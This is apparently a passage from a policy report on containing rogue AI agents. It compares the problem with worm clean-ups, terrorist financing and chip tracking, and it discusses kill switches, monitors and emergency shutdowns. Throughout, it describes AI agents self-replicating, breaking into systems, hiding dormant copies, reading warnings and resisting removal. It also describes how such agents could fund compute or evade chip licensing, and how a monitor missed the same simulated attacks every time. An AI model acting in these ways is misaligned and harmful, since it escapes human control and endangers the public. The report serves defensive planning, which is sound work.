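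None of these requires a scanner to recognise the worm. They would also protect against human intruders, so organisations have reason to adopt them even if no AI worm ever appears.

The researchers expected that their worm might interfere with any safeguard inside the simulated machines, so they put all the barriers outside, in the hypervisor and the systems supporting it. The worm rewrote parts of its own code several times after failed attacks, but it never got out. Similarly, a scanner that shares a machine with a capable agent is only as reliable as the barrier between them.

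### Cleaning machines without the owner's help

Many owners never install a patch or run a scanner, so defenders have long been tempted to do it for them. One difficulty, which Cohen saw in 1984, is that cleaned machines can catch the virus again if the system keeps running during the clean-up. He thought removal would probably fail unless the cleaning program spread faster than the virus or defenders interrupted some services, for example by isolating one group of users at a time.

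In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for more computers to enter. These searches produced so much traffic that they overloaded networks. Air Canada had trouble checking in passengers, and in September the US State Department lost its system for checking visa applicants for several hours. Welchia's author may have meant well, but could not test the worm on all the networks it would enter or recall it after its release.

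Police have since found a safer way to remove malware. PlugX is malware that lets an intruder control a computer remotely, and a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government used one version of it to steal information. Courthouse News reports that in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled the infected computers. By July 2024 French police had taken over the server. PlugX already contained a command to delete itself, so the French police and the FBI could send that command without adding software of their own. According to the US Justice Department, the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks under a series of court warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025.

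The operation avoided both problems that had made Welchia harmful. The cleaning command didn't spread from machine to machine, and it left the owners' legitimate files alone. The operation also largely avoided false alarms, because infected computers contacted the server themselves and nobody had to scan millions of machines and guess which were infected.

Neither advantage would automatically carry over to a rogue AI. An agent that plans for itself doesn't need to report to a server, so there might be no list of infected machines to seize. If the copies did share a message board, as the agents at OpenAI did, capturing it could reveal where many of them were. A rogue agent also has no built-in command to delete itself, unless its developer trained it to obey a secret one and that training survived. Without such a command, police would have to break into each machine and remove the software,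 and the agent might resist.

They would also have to be sure what they were deleting. No innocent person needs PlugX, but a company might have spent months adapting the same open-weight model that a rogue agent was using. Stopping the agent and keeping a locked copy of the files would be safer than deleting everything, and would leave investigators with a sample.

Even telling the owner would be harder if an AI agent controlled the computer, because the agent could read the warning email first. The FBI told the owners of computers infected with PlugX only after removing the malware, through their internet providers. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reports that the FBI gave no earlier warning because the hackers might have made changes in response.

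## Cutting off money and computing power

Defenders who can't find every copy of a rogue AI may still be able to cut off something that all the copies need. A choke point is a supply that an adversary needs and a few parties can cut off. Food isn't a choke point for terrorists because thousands of shops sell it, and a particular brand of phone isn't one because another brand works just as well.

| | Terrorist group | Cybercriminals | Rogue AI agent |
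|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Money | Servers, and a way to collect payments | Chips and electricity |
| Who can cut it off | Banks and money-transfer firms | Hosting firms, card networks, cryptocurrency exchanges | Chip makers, datacentre owners, power companies |
| Substitutes | Wages, loans, petty theft | Hosts abroad, other currencies | Stolen hardware, smaller models, a host that pays the bills |
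| If the supply stops completely | Members return to ordinary life and may regroup | Income stops, but the people and the code remain | Running copies stop, but stored weights remain |

### Why terrorists are hard to starve

The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plotters spent $400,000 to $500,000 on the attacks of September 2001. The hijackers opened American bank accounts in their own names, and their transactions did not stand out. Later attacks cost far less. The four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005, killing 52 people, spent under £8,000, according to the British government's account. Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied 40 jihadist plots in Europe and estimated in 2015 that about three-quarters had cost less than $10,000.

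A bank is unlikely to notice such sums, since people spend as much on a used car. Plotters can also raise the money from wages or loans, without a transfer from a foreign sponsor. The Commission compared starving terrorists of money to "trying to catch one kind of fish by draining the ocean". It thought investigators would gain more by using payment records to work out who was connected to whom.

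Financial controls are more effective against an organisation with a payroll. The CIA estimated that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before September 2001, mostly on things like training camps, salaries and payments to the Taliban. Islamic State halved its fighters' pay around the end of 2015, soon after American aircraft stepped up their bombing of its oil trade. But its members still killed 32 people in Brussels a few months later.

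Nobody knows how many attacks the controls have prevented, because a plot that fails for lack of money leaves few traces. The harm they do to other people is easier to see. In November 2001 the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, a company through which many Somalis abroad sent money to their families. The Commission's staff later reported that the FBI could not substantiate any link between the company and terrorism.

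### The bank accounts behind spam

Online criminals can rent servers from firms that ignore the police, but they may find it harder to replace a way of collecting money. In 2011 researchers led by Kirill Levchenko followed the links in spam emails and bought some of the advertised goods. The sellers used many web addresses, but three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods. When the owners of counterfeited brands complained to the card networks, banks closed many of the accounts. A seller could register a new web address in minutes, but opening a new merchant account took far longer.

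Ransomware gangs avoid banks by demanding cryptocurrency, but authorities can sometimes still recover the money. In June 2021 the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid a gang a month earlier. Most gangs also need an exchange to turn their cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An AI agent might not need one, because some firms that rent out chips accept cryptocurrency directly.

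### What it costs to run a copy

A terrorist can hold an ordinary job between attacks, so an inactive cell may cost its sponsors nothing. An AI agent takes up space on a chip even when it is idle, so it has to keep paying for that space or stealing it. If it stops paying rent, the chip's owner will give the space to another customer.

According to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory typically cost between $1.38 and $1.46 an hour in November 2026. That is enough memory for a compressed version of Qwen3.5-122B, the model that agents copied in the Palisade tests. At about $1.50 an hour, with 8,760 hours in a year, one copy costs

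$1.50 × 8,760 = $13,140 a year

Other hardware gives very different totals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the H100, a chip that many datacentres use, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, although the median advertised price was $3.53.

| Hardware for one copy | Price per hour | One copy for a year | 1,000 copies for a year |
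|---|---|---|---|
| A slower desktop chip with 119 GB of memory | $0.37 | $3,300 | $3.3 million |
| A chip with 96 GB of memory | $1.50 | $13,000 | $13 million |
| One H100 | $2.74 | $24,000 | $24 million |
| Eight H100s, for a larger model | $21.92 | $192,000 | $192 million |

The Commission's upper estimate for the cost of the September 2001 attacks was half a million dollars. That would keep one copy running for 38 years on a chip that costs $1.50 an hour, but 1,000 copies for only two weeks. The cost per agent may be lower than the table's figures, because a chip can work on several streams of text at once, so one running copy can serve several agents.

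How long an AI can survive without new funds depends on its savings and on what it earns. If *N* copies share savings of *R* dollars, and each costs *c* an hour to run and earns *r*, which is less than *c*, the money lasts

R / [N(c − r)] hours

Suppose an agent's copies have saved $100,000 between them, and each costs $1.50 an hour to run and earns 50 cents an hour. A thousand copies would run out of money in about four days. Ten would last almost 14 months, and one would last more than eleven years. An agent that ran short could therefore shut down most of its copies and keep a few running. Cutting off its money would reduce the number of running copies long before it stopped the last one.

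If *r* is greater than *c*, the savings never run out and the surplus pays for more chips. A copy that earned $3 an hour could support itself and one other. That is far less than a programmer's wage, so a model that can do paid programming should be able to earn it easily. Getting paid may be harder, because payment services check identities, as cloud companies do. These checks could be as useful against an AI as the banks were against spam, provided the AI couldn't buy a false identity or hire someone to open accounts.

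Stealing money would also work. GameOver Zeus took more than $100 million from its victims, enough to run 1,000 copies for more than seven years at $1.50 an hour each.

### Ways to avoid the bill

For an agent that steals its computing power, getting caught is a bigger danger than running out of money. It pays no rent for the hardware, and worms built by researchers have already run models on machines they captured. The owner bears the cost instead, and losing the use of a server with eight H100s, worth about $190,000 a year in rent, is a strong reason to investigate.

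People can also get by with less money and computing power by using a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less. These chips can't serve as a choke point because people already own huge numbers of them. However, the finding is based on benchmark scores, and small models may do worse at long tasks, as they did in Anthropic's replication experiments.

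Falling prices may do more than either of these to weaken the choke point. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. If the work that 1,000 copies do today for $13 million a year became cheaper at the average rate, its annual cost would fall to about $1 million after one year and $78,000 after two.

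This projection needs some caution. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Much of the 13-fold drop comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, rather than from lower chip rents. An agent that kept its original weights would miss that part of the saving.

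Cheaper computing also helps defenders. If an AI is dangerous only while it is more capable than the systems guarding against it, the choke point may therefore keep much of its value. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a disease, the price of that ability keeps falling however capable the defenders become. Controls on chips would then buy some time, which helps only if people use it to prepare.

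### Where the chips are

The supply of computing power is most concentrated at the chip-making stage. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, notes that nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, when a factory joins the processor to its memory.

Most of the finished chips end up in the United States. It has acquired 72% of the computing power that countries have added since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78%, according to 何. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

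AI computing power is far more concentrated than the world's supply of cash, and a handful of governments could do a great deal together to restrict it. But within each country it has many owners. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large sites, some still under construction, account for about 27% of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to 12 million H100s. The rest would be equivalent to about 32 million more. If one in 10,000 of those were badly guarded, an agent would have 3,200 to choose from.

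Stopping production would keep the total from growing but wouldn't take these chips away. Preventing growth matters because new capacity is doubling every nine months. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips that companies make over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, so a rogue population of 1,000 would be a tiny fraction of the agents those chips could run.

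### Tracking chips like uranium

If the authorities know where every chip is and can turn it off, anyone using an unguarded chip risks being found and cut off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. The main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but the same controls could apply to a rogue AI.

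Under their scheme, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and would have to report resales. Inspectors would visit datacentres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras. Satellite images would help find undeclared sites. Officials would also confirm the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

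Unlike uranium, a chip can be programmed to restrict its own use. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest updating the software built into chips so that each one must regularly renew a digital permit to keep working. Chips could also be set to connect only to others on an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large system in secret.

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from computers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* must satisfy

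d ≤ vt/2

where *v* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within four milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant but can't make it seem closer. The chip must sign its replies with a secret key, or a device in the right country could answer for it.

The uranium comparison is good in some respects. Chips and uranium are both physical, hard to make and essential to the final product. Rivals might also cooperate over chips as they have over nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States helped Russia secure Soviet stocks in the 1990s because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

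The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same from year to year, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps shrinking. A rule that covered every dangerous quantity of chips today could miss many in two years unless governments kept lowering the threshold. Each reduction would bring more ordinary buyers under the rule, since universities, hospitals and game studios all buy AI chips, whereas enriched uranium has few legitimate users.

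Trade statistics suggest that smuggling is already common. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap is large, but it isn't proof of smuggling, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the software features would only reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain. They expect protection to improve gradually as owners replace old chips with more secure ones.

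Foreign buyers may also object to a chip that another government can disable. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to ask whether the chips it sold in China could be disabled this way, and Nvidia publicly denied building in any kill switch. A criminal or an AI that got control of the permit system could use it to shut down everyone else's chips.

A more basic difficulty is that tracking chips would not expose a rogue AI that rents a server under a false name, because the chip would be where its licence says it should be. Tracking would help more against a government that wanted to shelter an AI, by making chips harder to acquire. It would also give investigators a list of datacentres to contact, which would save time in an emergency.

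### Last resorts

Authorities dealing with a rogue AI would normally start by asking a datacentre's owner to switch off the affected servers. Cutting the electricity from outside would take longer, since large datacentres usually have generators and fuel. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes how the response could then escalate to shutting down networks, whole datacentres and finally parts of the power grid. He notes that life-support equipment could lose power as a result. He also warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, so restoring the power before removing them could allow it to start running again.

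Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, considers a case in which none of this is enough and an AI that has spread around the world threatens humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States could try alone and at short notice.

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space creates an **electromagnetic pulse**, a burst of energy that can send damaging voltages through wires and electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how many computers this would disable. Ordinary walls weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength, so large datacentres could be among the better protected targets. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to expose an area the size of the mainland United States to a strong pulse, and about 150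 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

The damage to power grids could be catastrophic, and people would need electricity and communications to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions for using this option are extremely unlikely to be met, especially on a global scale.

A **global internet shutdown** would be meant to stop copies of an AI from spreading and working together. The internet is a collection of separate networks that exchange routing information, and if the largest withdrew their routes, most of it would become unreachable. The American government would need to control nearly all of these networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

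Another approach would target the system that converts web names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection would be more robust, but networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic but not stop it, because satellites and companies' private links would remain.

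Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, traffic control and public safety services, and would hamper the people trying to coordinate the response. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Every existing copy could keep running on its own machine, and someone would still have to find it without using the internet.

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, which would also deprive the computers' owners of it. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue copies. It would have to be skilled at hacking, a match for the rogue AI, and under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because the restrictions that keep it safe could also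 make it lose.

The hunter would have one large advantage, because its operators could give it entire datacentres while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from stolen machines. Even an imperfect choke point helps here by limiting how much the rogue AI can get. Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. An error in either kind of tool could spread through other people's computers, as Welchia's did in 2003.

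A pulse or an internet shutdown would cause widespread harm in order to stop one AI, and Vermeer doubts that any of the three options would stop it. He recommends agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand and, above all, preventing such a crisis. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, suggests making shutdowns less harmful by strengthening food supplies, drug supplies and power systems in advance. Officials would then be more willing to order a shutdown while it could still work.

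### Off switches

Companies are trying to build AI kill switches, which would be much less drastic. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the state of this work in September 2026. A company can turn off a single server, but a powerful AI system runs across many, so no single switch can shut it down.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its procedure for dealing with dangerous agents. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default addresses the mistake staff made in June 2026, when they let the test continue after an alarm. The company wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

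Such a switch depends on a monitor that detects the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitor with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times. The monitor caught eight every time and missed twenty every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the passwords and other credentials that an agent needs to act. Blocking them could disable an agent even if copies of it are still running, as long as the copies depend on credentials that the operator controls. An agent that had created its own accounts could keep using them.

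The switches at OpenAI and Anthropic work on machines and models that the companies already control, so they can't stop an AI that is running on someone else's server. A switch inside the chip could still stop it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it into every such chip.

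If each chip had to renew its licence weekly, a refusal to renew would take up to seven days to stop an agent, which could move to another chip in that time. Hourly renewal would give an agent far less time to escape, but a fault in the licensing system could stop legitimate work around the world within an hour. In either case, officials would need to know which chips to refuse, or else refuse them all.

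### Short attacks and long campaigns

A terrorist cell that loses its funding keeps its members, who can live on their wages while they plan. An AI that loses its chips can't even plan. The AI is therefore easier to stop than a terrorist group if it needs large servers, if the owners of nearly all such servers are willing to cut it off, and if doing harm would take many copies months of work. Success would then make the AI more vulnerable, because running more copies would mean larger bills and more theft for someone to notice.

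The advantage disappears if the harm is quick. If each of the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face had used one chip at $1.50 an hour for the two and a half days of the intrusion, the total would have been $63,000, a fraction of what the September 2001 attacks cost to carry out. The real agents ran on OpenAI's hardware and probably cost more, but an AI planning a short attack wouldn't need a steady income, and a bank would find it hard to notice a few days' rent.

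Cutting off supplies also does little to an AI that can run on a home computer, or to one whose host government pays for its chips and electricity. It might stop every running copy of a larger AI that has no such host, but still leave the weights on a disk. Years without money can break up a terrorist group, but someone could restart a stored model years later, when the chips it needs may be cheaper.

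## Policies and institutions borrowed from security

Clean-ups, chip controls and shutdowns all assume that officials know they are facing a rogue AI. In a real attack they might not know for days, and their first plans would depend on which familiar enemy they suspected.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem that RAND ran four times with different groups over two months from the spring of 2025. The participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading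 worldwide and taking over factories.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. The last column of this table adds what a wrong guess might cost.

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted | Possible cost if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to stop China acting elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan | A conflict with a country whose help they need |
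| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | Weeks spent hunting people who had no part in it |
| A rogue AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks | If China was the attacker, it learns how the defence works |

A government can't mobilise against China while asking for its help with a joint search, so the players had to work out who was responsible (attribution) before they could choose between the two. They also wanted a private channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

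About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest researchers. A two-hour role play is weak evidence of what a real government would do, and it can't show how likely such an attack is. But the plans conflict regardless of who took part.

### Why attribution is harder with an AI

Investigators of an ordinary cyberattack look for reused code, rented servers and a motive. When an AI agent carries out the attack, they have to find out which machines it ran on, which model it was, and whether a person told it to attack. Identifying the model may not help much in establishing whether a person was responsible, because anyone, including an American criminal, could be running an open-weight model from a Chinese company, or an agent could be running it with nobody in charge.

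*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. Investigators need the agent's full records to establish that nobody directed it, and often only the operator has those records. A government that had ordered an attack could withhold them and claim that its agent had gone rogue.

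Some steps make sense whoever is responsible. The players listed strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating datacentres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Officials could start on these while the investigation continued, but retaliation and diplomacy would have to wait until they knew who was responsible.

### Emergency response teams

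When the Morris worm spread in November 1988, nobody had the job of stopping it. It reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet within hours, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris Worm*. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* recounts that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the US military's research agency, led the response for 72 hours. Researchers at several universities had each worked out part of what the worm did, and the two men helped them check and share their fixes.

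On 14 November, less than two weeks later, Carnegie Mellon University opened the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). Victims could call it, and researchers could use it to combine what they knew. A worldwide association of such teams followed in 1990 and grew to more than 300 members. William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, thinks many teams work better than one central team because "nobody would trust that team sufficiently."

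AI companies have the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face spent days investigating the same break-in without knowing it, and a team that both companies trusted might have matched their reports sooner. Carnegie Mellon's CERT division started an AI response team in 2023. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has issued new guidance on stopping AI agents that have broken into a system (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). But the White House left CISA out of the AI task force it set up in autumn 2026. Experts said this could make it harder for the task force to work with the companies that run essential services (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

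A response team also needs different skills for an AI. In 1988 researchers could work out what the worm would do next by taking its code apart. Nobody can predict an agent's next move from its weights in the same way, so the team would need people and tools that are mostly at AI companies. The RAND players noticed this and suggested arranging partnerships with the companies in advance.

### Disclosing flaws

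Publishing a flaw in a program helps attackers, but a maker who hears about it privately may do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who found the flaw tells the maker in confidence and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and most users get a fix before attackers learn about the flaw.

Reporting flaws to software makers works when an AI finds them in ordinary software, although makers may receive more reports than they can handle. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group that brings AI developers together with essential services to share information about such flaws and coordinate fixes. In Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), a critic of an earlier version of the idea argues that government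 clearinghouses rarely deliver useful information in time, and that the proposed one would mainly extend state control over AI.

Coordinated disclosure works less well for flaws in an AI model itself. Developers patch jailbreaks one at a time, so there may be no complete fix to release when the disclosure deadline arrives. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the finder then has to warn all of them.

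### Layers that fail together

Security engineers assume that any single layer of defense will miss some attacks, so they use several in a row. If *n* layers each miss an attack with probability *p*, independently of one another, all of them miss it with probability *p*ⁿ. Three such layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand.

Now suppose there is also a probability *b* that one shared weakness defeats every layer at once. The chance of a miss becomes

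b + (1 − b)pⁿ

With *b* at 5%, the three layers miss about 5.1% of attacks, roughly fifty times as many as before. Ten more layers of the same kind would hardly lower that rate, because almost all the remaining risk comes from *b*.

This problem is severe when AI developers use one model to watch another, because models trained on similar data may overlook the same things. Anthropic's monitor missed the same twenty simulated attacks every time, so ten copies of it would have done no better against them than one.

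Layers that work in different ways are more likely to be independent. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests narrow permissions, a record of each agent's actions, and limits on how fast an agent can act. For example, a cap on orders per hour holds even if the agent's reasons for placing more sound good. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to test and protect their monitors, and to check that containment works before restarting an agent.

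### Planning for recovery

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled computers across the shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk was partly lucky, because the malware had wiped every copy of the records that controlled who could log in to the network except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected in time. Companies keep offline backups so that they can recover without such luck.

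Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, want AI policy to focus on this kind of resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that experts disagree too deeply about AI's dangers for governments to base policy on one forecast. Restricting powerful models to a few companies would make sense under some forecasts, but it would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Better defences, incident reporting and early warning would help under most forecasts.

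They also want most defences against misuse placed where the attack arrives. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links.

The main objection is that recovery is impossible after some losses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that trial and error can't work for disasters that would end humanity, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. If the yearly chance of such a disaster is 0.1%, the chance of avoiding one for fifty years is about 95%. Halving the damage from every smaller incident would be well worth doing, but it wouldn't change the 95% unless it also made the disaster less likely.

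Resilience might well keep some disasters from becoming irrecoverable. Vaccine factories and spare hospital beds could do this for an engineered disease, and Jackson names AI-assisted outbreaks as a case where resilience may matter a great deal. It would help less against an AI that could also take over the factories and hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is unlikely to gain that much power suddenly, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and can keep control as they do. So the dispute is largely about whether smaller failures will come first and give people time to prepare.

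Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios and expects frequent, smaller AI accidents. He draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that serious failures are inevitable in systems that have no slack and whose parts interact in complicated ways. Power companies and hospitals can create slack by keeping a way to work without AI, though they have to pay for staff and equipment they seldom use. Jackson notes that most such measures don't depend on knowing who caused an incident. This makes them especially useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise.

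### Sharing intelligence and acting early

Counterterrorism officers try to prevent attacks, which depends on putting scattered clues together. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future September 11 hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't have them put on a watch list until August 2001. The United States later created the National Counterterrorism Center to bring such information together.

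Clues about dangerous AI are also scattered among competing companies. The European Union's scientific advisers have warned that many AI incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Companies may hesitate to tell rivals or regulators about an embarrassing failure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends permanent arrangements for governments and AI companies to share information and manage crises together.

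The American arrangements are still mostly voluntary, as another research institute, CNAS (2026), points out. In 2025 the White House ordered a centre for sharing information on AI security. In February 2026 an official working on it could not say when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Such a centre would not replace compulsory incident reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuous exchange of lessons from formal notice to the authorities of a particular incident.

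Acting early against an AI raises fewer moral problems than acting early against a person. Police who arrest a suspected plotter too soon may jail someone innocent, whereas a developer that pauses an agent by mistake loses some computing time and work. A developer can therefore act on much weaker evidence than a court would need. This advantage mostly disappears when the suspect might be any customer of a cloud company, because finding the suspect could mean inspecting what all the customers do.

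### Surveillance and emergency powers

The CSIS brief describes systems that can transcribe and translate phone calls and give each one a threat score. Such a system would have the same false-alarm problem as a scan for rogue AIs, and officials may trust its scores too much. The brief warns that surveillance justified by terrorism could become a means of political control. It recommends judicial review, open oversight and independent audits.

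Surveillance can also greatly reduce privacy while adding little security. For years the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 an independent oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the September 11 attacks, and his successors kept renewing it. Congress's authorisation of force against those behind the attacks later became the legal basis for fighting Islamic State, which had not carried them out. A power to shut down computers during an AI emergency could be extended to other uses in a similar way. Two of RAND's four groups raised concerns about security and civil rights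 when they discussed fitting networked products with shutdown switches, since a government could use the same switches against protesters.

### How much to spend on an unlikely disaster

According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if they certainly were.

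Treating a 1% chance of disaster as a certainty is appealing when the possible harm is enormous, but this rule can't guide a choice among several unlikely dangers. In RAND's exercise, an adviser might have seen at least a 1% chance that China was responsible and at least a 1% chance that a rogue AI was. Treating both as certain would have meant preparing to fight China while relying on its help against the AI.

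John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, used cost-benefit analysis instead. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) they estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the 2001 attacks. They asked how many attacks would otherwise have to succeed each year for this to be worthwhile. If *C* is the yearly cost, *L* the loss from one attack and *r* the share of the risk that the extra spending removes, the break-even number is

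N = C / (rL)

Mueller and Stewart assumed that *r* was 45%. For an attack that would do $100 million of damage, such as a car bomb in Times Square, the answer is 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. For one that would cost $200 billion, on the scale of September 2001, it is one about every fourteen months. They concluded that most of the extra spending was not justified. Defenders can reply that the spending deterred attacks nobody heard about, but it would have had to deter a great many to be justified.

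The same formula can support heavy spending on AI safety. Suppose a disaster would cost $20 trillion, and a programme costs $75 billion a year and removes 45% of the risk. The programme breaks even if the yearly chance of disaster is about 1 in 120. If it removes only 1% of the risk, it breaks even only if that chance is almost 40%. So a government needs evidence both that the danger is real and that the measure works, and Cheney's rule requires neither. For AI, both *r* and the yearly chance are mostly guesswork, and no sum of money can represent human extinction.

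In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom takes the case for prevention much further. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from ordinary materials. Millions of people could then destroy a city, some of them would, and punishing them afterwards would be too late to save it.

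Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world greatly improves its ability to police individuals and to act together. As an extreme example of such policing, he describes everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while software scans the recordings for forbidden work. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such a system could help a tyrant stay in power.

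In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the assumption that someone will develop dangerous technologies whatever society decides. They worry that arguments about catastrophe could justify sweeping powers, and they prefer more democratic control over which technologies people develop. The hypothesis could also support surveillance indefinitely, because no number of harmless inventions can prove that the urn contains no black ball.

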